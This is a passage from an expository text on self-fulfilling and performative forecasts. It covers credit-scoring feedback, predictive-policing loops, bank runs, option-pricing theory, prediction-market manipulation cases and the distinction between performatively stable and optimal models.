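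*Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) compared borrowers who fell just above or just below the cutoff for a downgrade because of currency movements. The downgrade was statistically detectable for no more than five months, but downgraded borrowers received less credit over the next three years. They were also more likely to leave the consumer loan market, even though they were more likely to pay down their most overdue loans. Among people who had received the worst rating from every lender, the rating itself explained 25% to 65% of the later fall in borrowing.

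This is good evidence that a rating can restrict credit regardless of the borrower's finances. It doesn't show that the rating causes default, and the extra repayments suggest that some borrowers treated the downgrade as a warning.

Governments have also erased bad credit records. In 2012 a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of the country's adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) trained one model on data that included the erased records and another on data without them. The difference between each person's two forecasts showed whether the law had changed their apparent risk. The researchers then compared changes in borrowing between people whose forecast had changed and people whose forecast had stayed the same.

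Borrowing rose by about 12% among people whose predicted risk of default fell, and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted risk rose. The second group was larger, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Many in that group were poorer people with clean records, whom banks could no longer distinguish from people who had defaulted. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%.

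If a bad forecast causes default, actual default should have fallen in the first group and risen in the second. The estimated changes were in those directions but were not statistically significant. Within three years, the number of people with a recorded default had almost returned to its old level, partly because many people whose records were erased had defaulted again.

Another Chilean case suggests the opposite. A lender offered lower instalments to customers in default, and also offered a clean public record to those who owed more than a fixed amount. *The value of a good credit reputation* compares customers on either side of that amount. Those who could get the clean record borrowed more from other banks and then defaulted more. In the United States, credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports in 2017. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information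 in Consumer Credit Markets*, this raised card limits by 6% for people whose records were removed, and their card debt rose by the same percentage.

Citron and Pasquale's claim is therefore strongest for people who get a loan and pay more for it, although the Mexican experiment suggests that the effect is usually modest. For people who are refused, the prediction may prevent the default it forecasts, because they have no loan to default on. They may still suffer from being unable to borrow for a car repair or a deposit on a flat. Default rates don't capture this distress, so a lender or regulator that wants to test the claim should also track bankruptcies, employment and unpaid bills.

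### A wrong refusal is never corrected

Refusals create a separate problem, which computer scientists call selective labels. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, here repayment or default, and the lender gets one only for the applicants it accepts. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish this problem from the loop in which a higher interest rate causes default. A refusal may not change the applicant's ability to repay.

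A lender that refuses a group of applicants because it overestimates their default rate cannot discover the error from its own loan records. Suppose the lender earns $250 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $1,000 on each default, so lending is profitable if fewer than 20% of borrowers default. Its model predicts 30% default for a group whose true rate is 10%, and the lender refuses them all. Next year's data include nobody from that group, so they provide no evidence for correcting the forecast when the model is retrained. If the model instead predicts 10% for a group whose true rate is 30%, the lender approves the loans, soon sees the defaults, and can correct the forecast.

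Monitoring accepted loans won't reveal the problem, because the model may be badly wrong about everyone who didn't receive a loan even if it is perfectly calibrated for everyone who did.

The direct remedy is to accept a few applicants at random from those the model would refuse. If the lender makes 200 such loans, it should see about 60 defaults if the model is right and about 20 if the true rate is 10%. It loses about $25,000 if the model is right, but if the true rate is 10%, it makes about $25,000 and learns that it had been turning away good customers. The borrowers also bear some of the risk, since those who default will have a worse credit record than if the lender had refused them.

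Existing data can sometimes fill part of the gap. A lender can ask a credit bureau how refused applicants fared with other lenders, although their loans may have had different terms. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed using differences between decision-makers. If a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, the most lenient officer will approve some people whom stricter colleagues would have refused. The bank can see from those loans how such people repay, but it still has no information about applicants whom every officer would refuse.

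The experiments on interest rates also don't show what a cheaper loan would do for people whom lenders normally exclude. Karlan and Zinman studied former clients with good repayment histories, at a lender that turned down half of its new applicants. Everyone in the Mexican experiment already had a card.

### From crime records to patrols and back

Police forces use place-based software to predict where crime will occur and person-based software to predict who will commit it or become a victim. Place-based software learns mostly from recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers have been.

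Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but police have 10 past records from area A and 9 from area B. Each day the patrol goes to the area with more records and logs 5 crimes there. The first patrol goes to A, which then has 15 records, so the next patrol goes there too. After ten days, A has 60 records and B still has 9. The forecast that A will have more recorded crime is correct every day, and the patrol never goes to B, where it would find crimes that count against the forecast.

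The result depends on the rule for assigning patrols and on where the records come from.

| Rule over ten days | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first patrol | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Patrol always goes to the area with more records | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Patrol time divided in proportion to records | 36 | 33 | 53% |
| Patrol goes to the area with more records, and residents of each area also report 5 crimes a day | 110 | 59 | 65% |

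Dividing patrol time in proportion to records stops the gap from widening in this example but preserves the original error. Residents' reports help because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. But they aren't neutral either, since people who distrust the police may report less.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, examined this loop by applying PredPol's published algorithm to drug offences that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. PredPol was then a leading American vendor of place-based forecasts. For comparison, they estimated where drug use actually took place by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents.

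In the survey-based estimates, drug use was spread across much of the city, while in police records it was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, most of them poor and non-white. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those neighbourhoods. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the estimated rates of drug use were similar. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these extra records to the data, the predicted probability of crime in the same places rose.

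The simulation shows what the algorithm does with skewed records, but not what happened in Oakland, because no officers followed these forecasts and the extra 20% was an assumption. Drug offences were also a deliberately difficult test. They rarely have a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. PredPol said it didn't use drug offences in its forecasts. The survey has weaknesses too, since people may misreport their drug use, and using drugs at home is different from selling them on a street corner.

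### An urn that fills with one colour

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analysed the loop mathematically, using an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

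If A has a share p of the balls, and patrols discover crime there with probability a and in B with probability b, the expected number of new balls per day is

pa for A and (1 − p)b for B.

The crime recorded in each area thus depends on its crime rate multiplied by its share of patrols. When the two crime rates are equal, the shares eventually settle at levels determined largely by chance discoveries in the first few days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final division is equally likely. When A has even slightly more crime, its share of the balls approaches 100%, though slowly if the difference is small. An area with 55% of the crime could end up with nearly all the patrols.

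The proposed correction is to discard some discoveries from the area that receives more patrols. The department keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − p and a discovery in B with probability p. The expected additions become

p(1 − p)a for A and p(1 − p)b for B.

The effect of patrols now cancels out, and the urn approaches the true ratio of a to b. For example, if A receives 80% of patrols, the department keeps 20% of the discoveries there and 80% of those in B. Pollsters similarly give less weight to a group they have sampled too heavily.

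The correction works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. In the example with 60 and 9 records, area B received no patrols, so it had no new records to reweight. The model also assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime everywhere and that their presence doesn't reduce it. Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but doesn't remove it unless the department also applies the correction to discovered crimes.

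### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) studied arrests by officers who followed crime forecasts. Patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a map from either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random each day. The officers didn't know which they had. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The number of arrests was higher in the places the algorithm selected, but not once the researchers adjusted for the higher crime rates there.

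Random assignment makes this a fair comparison between the algorithm and the analysts. But both relied on the department's records, so any bias in those records could have biased both maps to the same extent. The trial had no days without a forecast, and it wasn't designed to test whether new arrests distorted later forecasts. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders of PredPol, which sold the technology.

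The findings don't contradict the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles forecasts concerned burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so the records depended less on patrols. A police force checking for a feedback loop should therefore examine each type of crime separately.

### When patrols prevent the predicted crime

The Los Angeles trial also produced evidence that patrols deterred crime. In an earlier analysis, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler and colleagues (2015) estimated that patrols following the algorithm's map reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those following the analysts' map had no significant effect. In a wider review, *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime*, Braga and colleagues (2019) found that 62 of 78 tests of concentrated policing showed a noticeable fall in crime. How much the forecasts themselves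 contribute is less certain, since police can find many of the same places with an ordinary map of past crime.

A patrol can deter some crimes and also increase the share of the rest that police record. Suppose an area would have C crimes without a patrol, and police would record a share r of them. If a patrol deters a fraction d of the crimes and police record a larger share s of the rest, recorded crime changes from rC to s(1 − d)C, so it rises whenever s(1 − d) is greater than r.

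Suppose victims report 60% of burglaries whether or not there is a patrol. If patrols deter 7% of burglaries, recorded burglaries also fall by 7%. Now suppose police record 2% of drug offences without a patrol and 10% with one. If the patrol cuts drug offences from 100 to 50, recorded offences still rise from 2 to 5. A department that judged the patrol by recorded drug offences would think it had failed and might send more officers.

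The burglary forecast has the opposite weakness. Once patrols reduce recorded burglaries, a retrained model may rank the area as safe. If the department then moves the officers elsewhere, burglaries may return. To measure the effect of either kind of patrol, the department could survey victims and randomly assign some areas or days to normal patrol.

### Police and lenders in 2025 and 2026

Several American cities have given up early forecasting systems. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells its own patrol-planning software, took over parts of the business. The news organisation The Markup (2023) checked 23,631 of Geolitica's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported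 crime of the predicted type. Plainfield police said they had rarely used the forecasts, so patrols probably did little to make them come true or to prevent the predicted crimes.

British police forces still use forecasts. In *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of the country's forces had used predictive systems, most of them place-based. In August 2025 the British government announced funding for a detailed crime map of England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030. The map is meant to combine police data with information from councils and social services. This could make it less dependent on where police patrol, unless those records also depend on where police focus their attention.

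European Union law treats forecasts about people more strictly than forecasts about places. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use software to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Under the European Commission's guidelines, place-based forecasts generally fall outside the ban, so it doesn't apply to the patrol loop in the example above.

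Lenders still use credit scores routinely. American mortgage lenders long relied on FICO scores for loans they sold to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July 2025 the companies' regulator announced that lenders could use a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, which can include rent payments. Rent data could help people with no borrowing history, but a lender still won't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

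In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. As Citron and Pasquale explain, its regulations require a lender's reasons for a refusal to accurately describe the factors it scored. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute errors in their credit reports and generally requires negative entries to be removed after seven years, or ten for bankruptcies. Neither law requires lenders to test whether refusals based on correct entries were mistakes.

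The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Data protection law then restricts its use and gives the person a right to human review. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to check training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A lender could partly meet the duty to check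 for bias by recording which applicants its model had excluded, but it would still need repayment outcomes for some of them to find out whether the model was wrong.

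## Financial markets and betting markets

A credit score affects one borrower at a time, but in a financial market thousands of people may act on the same forecast, and each has to guess what the others will do. A belief that a price will rise or a bank will fail can then come true because enough people hold it.

### One bank, two outcomes

The standard model of this comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig (1983). Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank puts the $10,000 into a project that doubles the money in two years. If the bank sells the project after one year, it gets back only the $10,000. Twenty-five depositors will need cash after a year, but nobody knows at the start who they will be. The bank therefore offers a kind of insurance by letting anyone withdraw $128 after one year. Those who wait share whatever the project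 is worth after two.

If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank pays out $3,200. The other $6,800 grows to $13,600, and each of the remaining 75 depositors gets $181. But the bank has promised everyone $128 on demand, or $12,800 in total, and after one year it can raise only $10,000.

| Depositors who ask for money after one year | Payment to each of them | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
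| 25 | $128 | $181 |
| 50 | $128 | $144 |
| 57 | $128 | $126 |
| 70 | $128 | $69 |
| 100 | $128 for the first 78 | none wait |

A depositor who doesn't need the cash should wait if 56 or fewer others withdraw and run if 57 or more do. If everyone forecasts 25 withdrawals, 25 people withdraw, and if everyone forecasts 100, all 100 try to. Both forecasts are fixed points, and the bank's investments are equally sound either way. Diamond and Dybvig mention several things that could shift depositors from one forecast to the other, including a run at another bank and a gloomy government forecast. If enough depositors believe a forecaster, that forecaster can therefore choose which of the two forecasts comes true, which makes the forecaster hard to score.

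The insurance creates the risk of a run. If the bank paid only $100 after one year, early withdrawals would never reduce what the others received, so nobody would have a reason to run. But the 25 people who need cash early would each get $28 less.

Diamond and Dybvig consider two remedies. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals, so that patient depositors know their money is safe. This works badly if the number of people who really need cash varies. Government deposit insurance works even then, because a depositor's payment no longer depends on what the others do. Insurance removes the second fixed point, so a forecast of a run is wrong.

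Real banks that suffer runs are often less sound than the one in the model. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, but the bank had already lost heavily on its bonds. Correia, Luck and Verner (2024) found in *Failing Banks* that most American bank failures since the 1860s, including those that involved runs, were predictable from the banks' deteriorating accounts. Panics at healthy banks therefore seem to be uncommon, though a forecast of failure may still determine whether a weak bank survives.

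### The Black-Scholes formula

Sociologists have argued that a financial theory can also make itself true. Their main example is a formula for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, K, on a certain date. The formula gives its value as

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

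Here S is the share's current price, T is the time left, r is the interest rate, and N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price moves. Because a trader can copy the option's payoff by holding shares and debt and constantly adjusting both, the option should cost as much as the copy.

A trader can look up every input to the formula except σ. To test the formula, the trader can calculate σ from the market prices of several options on the same share with the same expiry date but different values of K. If the formula is right, every price gives the same σ.

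MacKenzie and Millo (2003) traced the use of the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula at the Chicago Board Options Exchange in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, and MacKenzie continued the history in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). When the exchange opened in 1973, the prices of some options differed from the formula's values by 30% to 40%. Fischer Black then started selling sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the sheet's values and sold those priced above them, which pushed market prices towards the formula's values. Between 1976 and 1978, the typical gap was about 2%.

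The fit broke down after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Since then, options that pay out in a large fall have cost more than the formula predicts. MacKenzie suggests that option theory may have contributed to the crash. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a method derived from the theory, in which they sold shares as prices fell. Their selling would have pushed prices down further and helped cause the kind of sudden fall that the formula assumes will not happen.

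*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises the kinds of influence that MacKenzie distinguishes. "Generic" performativity means only that people use a model. Performativity is "effective" if using the model changes what people do, and "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if it makes the world more like the model. Only Barnesian performativity is self-fulfilling. MacKenzie calls the opposite, in which using a model makes the world less like it, "counterperformativity".

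The rival explanation is that the formula was a good approximation all along, and prices moved towards it because the new exchange became busier and cheaper to trade on. In support of this view, Moore and Juh (2006) found in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes* that investors in Johannesburg between 1908 and 1922 had a good intuitive grasp of what determines an option's value, although no formula existed.

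MacKenzie's evidence that the formula changed how people traded is strong, but his evidence that it made prices fit is weaker. The Chicago history is inconclusive because it is a before-and-after comparison, with no second exchange where traders lacked the formula. The 1987 break is also inconclusive. Traders may have ignored the risk of a crash because they trusted the formula, or because they hadn't seen a crash for decades.

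### Ratings and share tips that move prices

Credit ratings provide better evidence, because a rating sometimes changes when the borrower's finances don't. Rating agencies grade how likely a company or government is to repay its bonds. American rules limit the risky bonds that some investors can hold, and only ratings from agencies certified by the regulator counted for this purpose. In February 2003 the regulator certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, which had already been publishing its ratings.

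Investors therefore learned nothing new about the companies, but the agency's ratings now had legal force. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that companies' borrowing costs then moved in the direction of the newly certified rating. When that rating was one grade better than the other agencies' ratings, the cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect was larger near the cut-off between "investment grade" and riskier bonds, where many of the rules apply.

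In a second case, ratings affected more than the price of debt. In 2010 the rating agency Moody's moved American cities and counties onto its scale for companies, which raised many of their ratings although their finances had not changed. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, found that local governments with higher ratings spent more, and that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by about $1.90. Higher income makes a government more able to repay, so issuing the new ratings may have made them slightly more accurate.

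Neither study shows that a bad rating causes default. Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) shows how it could. If a loan contract raises the interest rate after a downgrade, the higher payments can make default more likely, as in the earlier lending example. Two different ratings can then both be correct for the same company, because the higher one leaves it stable and the lower one leads it to default.

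Share tips have shorter-lived effects. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2012), in *Market Madness?*, studied recommendations on the American television programme *Mad Money*. The recommended shares jumped overnight and then lost the gain over the next few months. The tips would have looked excellent if scored the next morning, but the later fall showed that prices had risen because viewers bought the shares, rather than because the companies were worth more.

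A famous investor's opinion can come true at first and then make itself wrong. Suppose one says that private equity, meaning funds that buy companies outside the stock market, is overpriced. Investors withdraw money, and the value of the funds falls as predicted. But the funds then have less to spend and keep only their best deals, so the return on each dollar rises. It is hard to measure how often this happens because many other things affect those returns.

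### Betting on an event and causing it

On a prediction market, a trader may be able to bet on an event and then bring it about alone, whereas a forecaster who publishes a share tip has to persuade others to act. Contracts on these markets typically pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that regulated American exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

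The Coinbase earnings call of October 2025 is the simplest case. Users of Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, had bet on which words people would say on the cryptocurrency company's quarterly call. DL News reported that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been watching the odds and ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the bets at $84,000. Under the rules reproduced in Accrue's *What will Coinbase say during their next earnings call?*, a word counted no matter who said it or in what context. Armstrong therefore changed the outcome itself, and the markets settled correctly. No evidence has emerged that he had bet on the call.

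The next month, in a case involving more money, American prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with deliberately throwing certain pitches badly so that gamblers could win bets on them. According to the indictment, the gamblers won more than $400,000 and the bribes came to a few thousand dollars. Both players pleaded not guilty. Sportsbooks working with Major League Baseball then limited bets on a single pitch to $200.

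In other cases, somebody changed the record that settled the bet. By mid-November 2025, almost $100 million was at stake on Polymarket in bets on the war in Ukraine, according to Meduza (2025). One $1.3 million market was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Polymarket settled such bets with a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map briefly showed a Russian advance that hadn't taken place. The advance vanished from the map after the market paid out.

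Some winners made as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, which implies they paid about 0.3 cents a share, when the market gave Russia a 0.3% chance. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit". It began labelling the map to show when each day's changes were final and removed a researcher's name from its website, but it did not say whether anyone had edited the map for money.

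In April 2026, interference with a measuring instrument in Paris appears to have changed the temperature used to settle bets, but not the weather itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 15 April the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that of the rest of the city, and a Polymarket user who had bet on a high of 22°C won $21,398. Meteorologists concluded that the rise could not have been natural. The French weather service found physical signs of interference with an instrument and complained to the police, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, which put the total winnings from such bets at about $34,000. The use of a hairdryer remains an allegation.

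A month earlier, bettors had tried to change a news report by threatening its author. Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at *The Times of Israel*, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground on 10 March, which mattered to a Polymarket bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian describes death threats from people who wanted the article rewritten. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* puts the bet at $23 million and says that Fabian was also offered bribes. Fabian refused, and Polymarket blocked the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities.

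Several independent maps or thermometers would make such records harder to falsify, but a second transcript would not have helped with the Coinbase call.

### When manipulation limits itself

Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation corrects itself. If a trader pushes a price too high, others can profit by betting against it. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that the prospect of this profit also encourages other traders to do more research, which can make prices more accurate. But the correction may be slow. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and found that the effect on prices faded but was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move.

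This argument concerns false prices. It fails if the trader can cause the event, because anyone who bets against that trader loses. What limits the trader then is the rising cost of buying more contracts. Suppose a contract costs p, the trader can raise the event's probability to q, and each contract bought raises the price by k. It pays to keep buying until the price reaches q. The trader then owns (q − p)/k contracts, bought at an average price of (p + q)/2, and the expected profit is

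(q − p)² / 2k.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and its price starts at 5 cents and rises by a cent for every 1,000 contracts bought. A trader who can make the event certain buys 95,000 contracts for $49,875 and collects $95,000, a profit of $45,125. A trader who can only raise the chance from 5% to 15% expects to make $500. Tampering is worthwhile if this profit outweighs the expense of the action and the risk of punishment. That rules out most attempts to swing a national election for the sake of a bet, but saying five words on a conference call takes almost no money or effort.

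The formula also implies that traders can profit more from tampering with the event in a large market, even though its price is harder to push to a false level. If it took 10,000 contracts to move the price by a cent, the first trader would make $451,250. A limit on the size of bets, such as baseball's $200, reduces this profit, but only if gamblers can't open many accounts.

Other traders can make tampering less profitable by noticing unusual purchases and copying them, which drives up the price sooner. Anonymous accounts make this harder. People on the losing side may also be able to influence the outcome, but often only one side can. Once "Web3" had been said on the Coinbase call, for example, nobody could undo it. Low profits also don't deter someone who changes the outcome as a joke.

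### New rules for event contracts

In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American regulator of these markets, publicised a case in which a political candidate had apparently traded on his own candidacy on Kalshi (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, 2026). A candidate can lose on purpose or withdraw. In March, the CFTC asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be easy to manipulate (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026). The guidance singled out sports contracts that depend on injuries or on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

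In June the CFTC proposed a fuller test in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The agency would weigh a contract's usefulness against the risk of manipulation, unclear settlement and insider trading. Contracts on war, terrorism or assassination would almost always fail, partly because someone might carry out an attack to collect the payout. The CFTC also feared that people planning an attack could bet against it to make it look unlikely and draw attention away from the target. Bets on who wins a game would usually pass, while bets on a single pitch, an injury or a referee's decision probably would not.

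The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

The test in the June proposal applies only to contracts about illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war and games. It would have covered the Myrnohrad and missile bets, but not bets on the temperature in Paris or the words said on an earnings call. Those bets fall under an older, more general rule that American exchanges must not list contracts that are easy to manipulate. The CFTC also acknowledged that banning a popular contract may move trading to foreign sites that it supervises less.

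## Choosing between a stable model and the lowest loss

An organisation that knows its forecasts change outcomes has to decide what counts as a good forecast. For the lender in the first section, a forecast of 10% default is right and a forecast of 0% is wrong, but the second has the lower expected squared error, 0.04 against 0.09. This conflict can't arise when the forecast doesn't affect outcomes, because the true probability then always has the lowest expected loss.

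### Two definitions of the best model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) put the problem in the form that machine learning researchers now use. A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. The data include people's features as well as their outcomes, because people may change their features in response to the model, as when a loan applicant closes a credit card to improve their score. The basic version has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution.

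Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that another model, φ, produces. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the stable model's own data:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′.

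A stable model has the lowest loss on the data produced by its own use, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. A stable model can therefore never have a lower performative risk than an optimal one, but it can have a higher one.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal x, which is either +1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is ½ + θx, and the actual chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ measures how much the signal reveals about the coin and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Let both be 0.2. When x = +1, the forecast is ½ + θ and the actual chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. When x = −1, the chances of heads and tails swap, so the losses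 are the same.

If the forecast is p and the actual chance is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster knows q, and it is largest when q is 50%. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. Substituting the forecast and the actual chance gives

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

A forecaster who ignores the feedback uses θ = μ = 0.2. A stable model's forecast must equal the actual chance, so θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. The optimal model is at the lowest point of the loss curve, where the slope −0.4 + 1.2θ is zero, which gives θ = 1/3. In general, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the results when x = +1.

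| Model | θ | Forecast | Actual chance | Uncertainty | Penalty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecast is nearly seven percentage points too high, which adds 0.0044 to the loss. But the overestimate also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.0086.

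### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two ways of reducing the loss. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement's loss on today's data, and reducing it is learning. The term in brackets is how much the loss changes because the data change, and making it negative is steering.

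Suppose the coin forecaster uses the stable model and is considering switching to the optimal one. On today's data the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Once it is in use, the coin's response lowers its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. An analyst would therefore reject the optimal model after comparing the two on stored records, but choose it after trying each on live tosses. A company that picks models by their live results can thus end up steering outcomes without intending to.

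Steering can lower the loss without exaggeration. Suppose the forecaster replaces the model that ignores feedback with the stable one. Learning lowers the loss from 0.1940 to 0.1925, and the coin's response then lowers it to 0.1875. Most of the improvement comes from steering, even though the new forecast is exactly right. To detect exaggeration, the forecaster has to compare forecasts with results. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the result is 77%.

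### When the two aims nearly agree

The choice often matters little if the data barely react. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the parameters of any stable model and any optimal model differ by at most

2Lε/γ.

L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. In the theorem, this movement is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the data points would have to travel to turn one set of data into the other. γ describes how sharply the loss curves. On fixed data, a model at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least γd²/2 higher than the best fit's.

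The proof bounds the distance d between the optimal model and the stable one by comparing the effects of learning and steering. On the stable model's data, switching to the optimal model raises the loss by at least γd²/2. The data then move by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's overall loss can't be higher than the stable model's, so Lεd must be at least γd²/2, and d can't exceed 2Lε/γ. For the coin, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2, so the limit is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

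For a single forecast p with a straight-line response R(p) = a + sp, squared error gives an exact answer. The performative risk is

PR(p) = a + (s − 2a)p + (1 − 2s)p².

If s is below ½, the curve bends upwards and its lowest point is at p = (2a − s)/(2 − 4s), provided this is between 0 and 1. The credit card experiment in Mexico suggested a slope of about 0.08. With a = 0.175, the stable forecast is 19% default. The optimal forecast is 16%, although 18.8% of borrowers would then default. It reduces the squared error by only about half a percent, from 0.1540 to 0.1533, so this lender would lose very little accuracy by choosing the stable forecast, which matches the actual default rate.

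If the slope s is above ½, the loss curve bends downwards, so the loss is lowest at a forecast of either 0% or 100%. This applies to the lender in the first section, whose slope is 0.6. It is therefore worth measuring the slope before choosing whether to aim for a stable model or the lowest loss.

### When a stable model is the worst choice

The distance theorem gives no useful guarantee if L or ε is large enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

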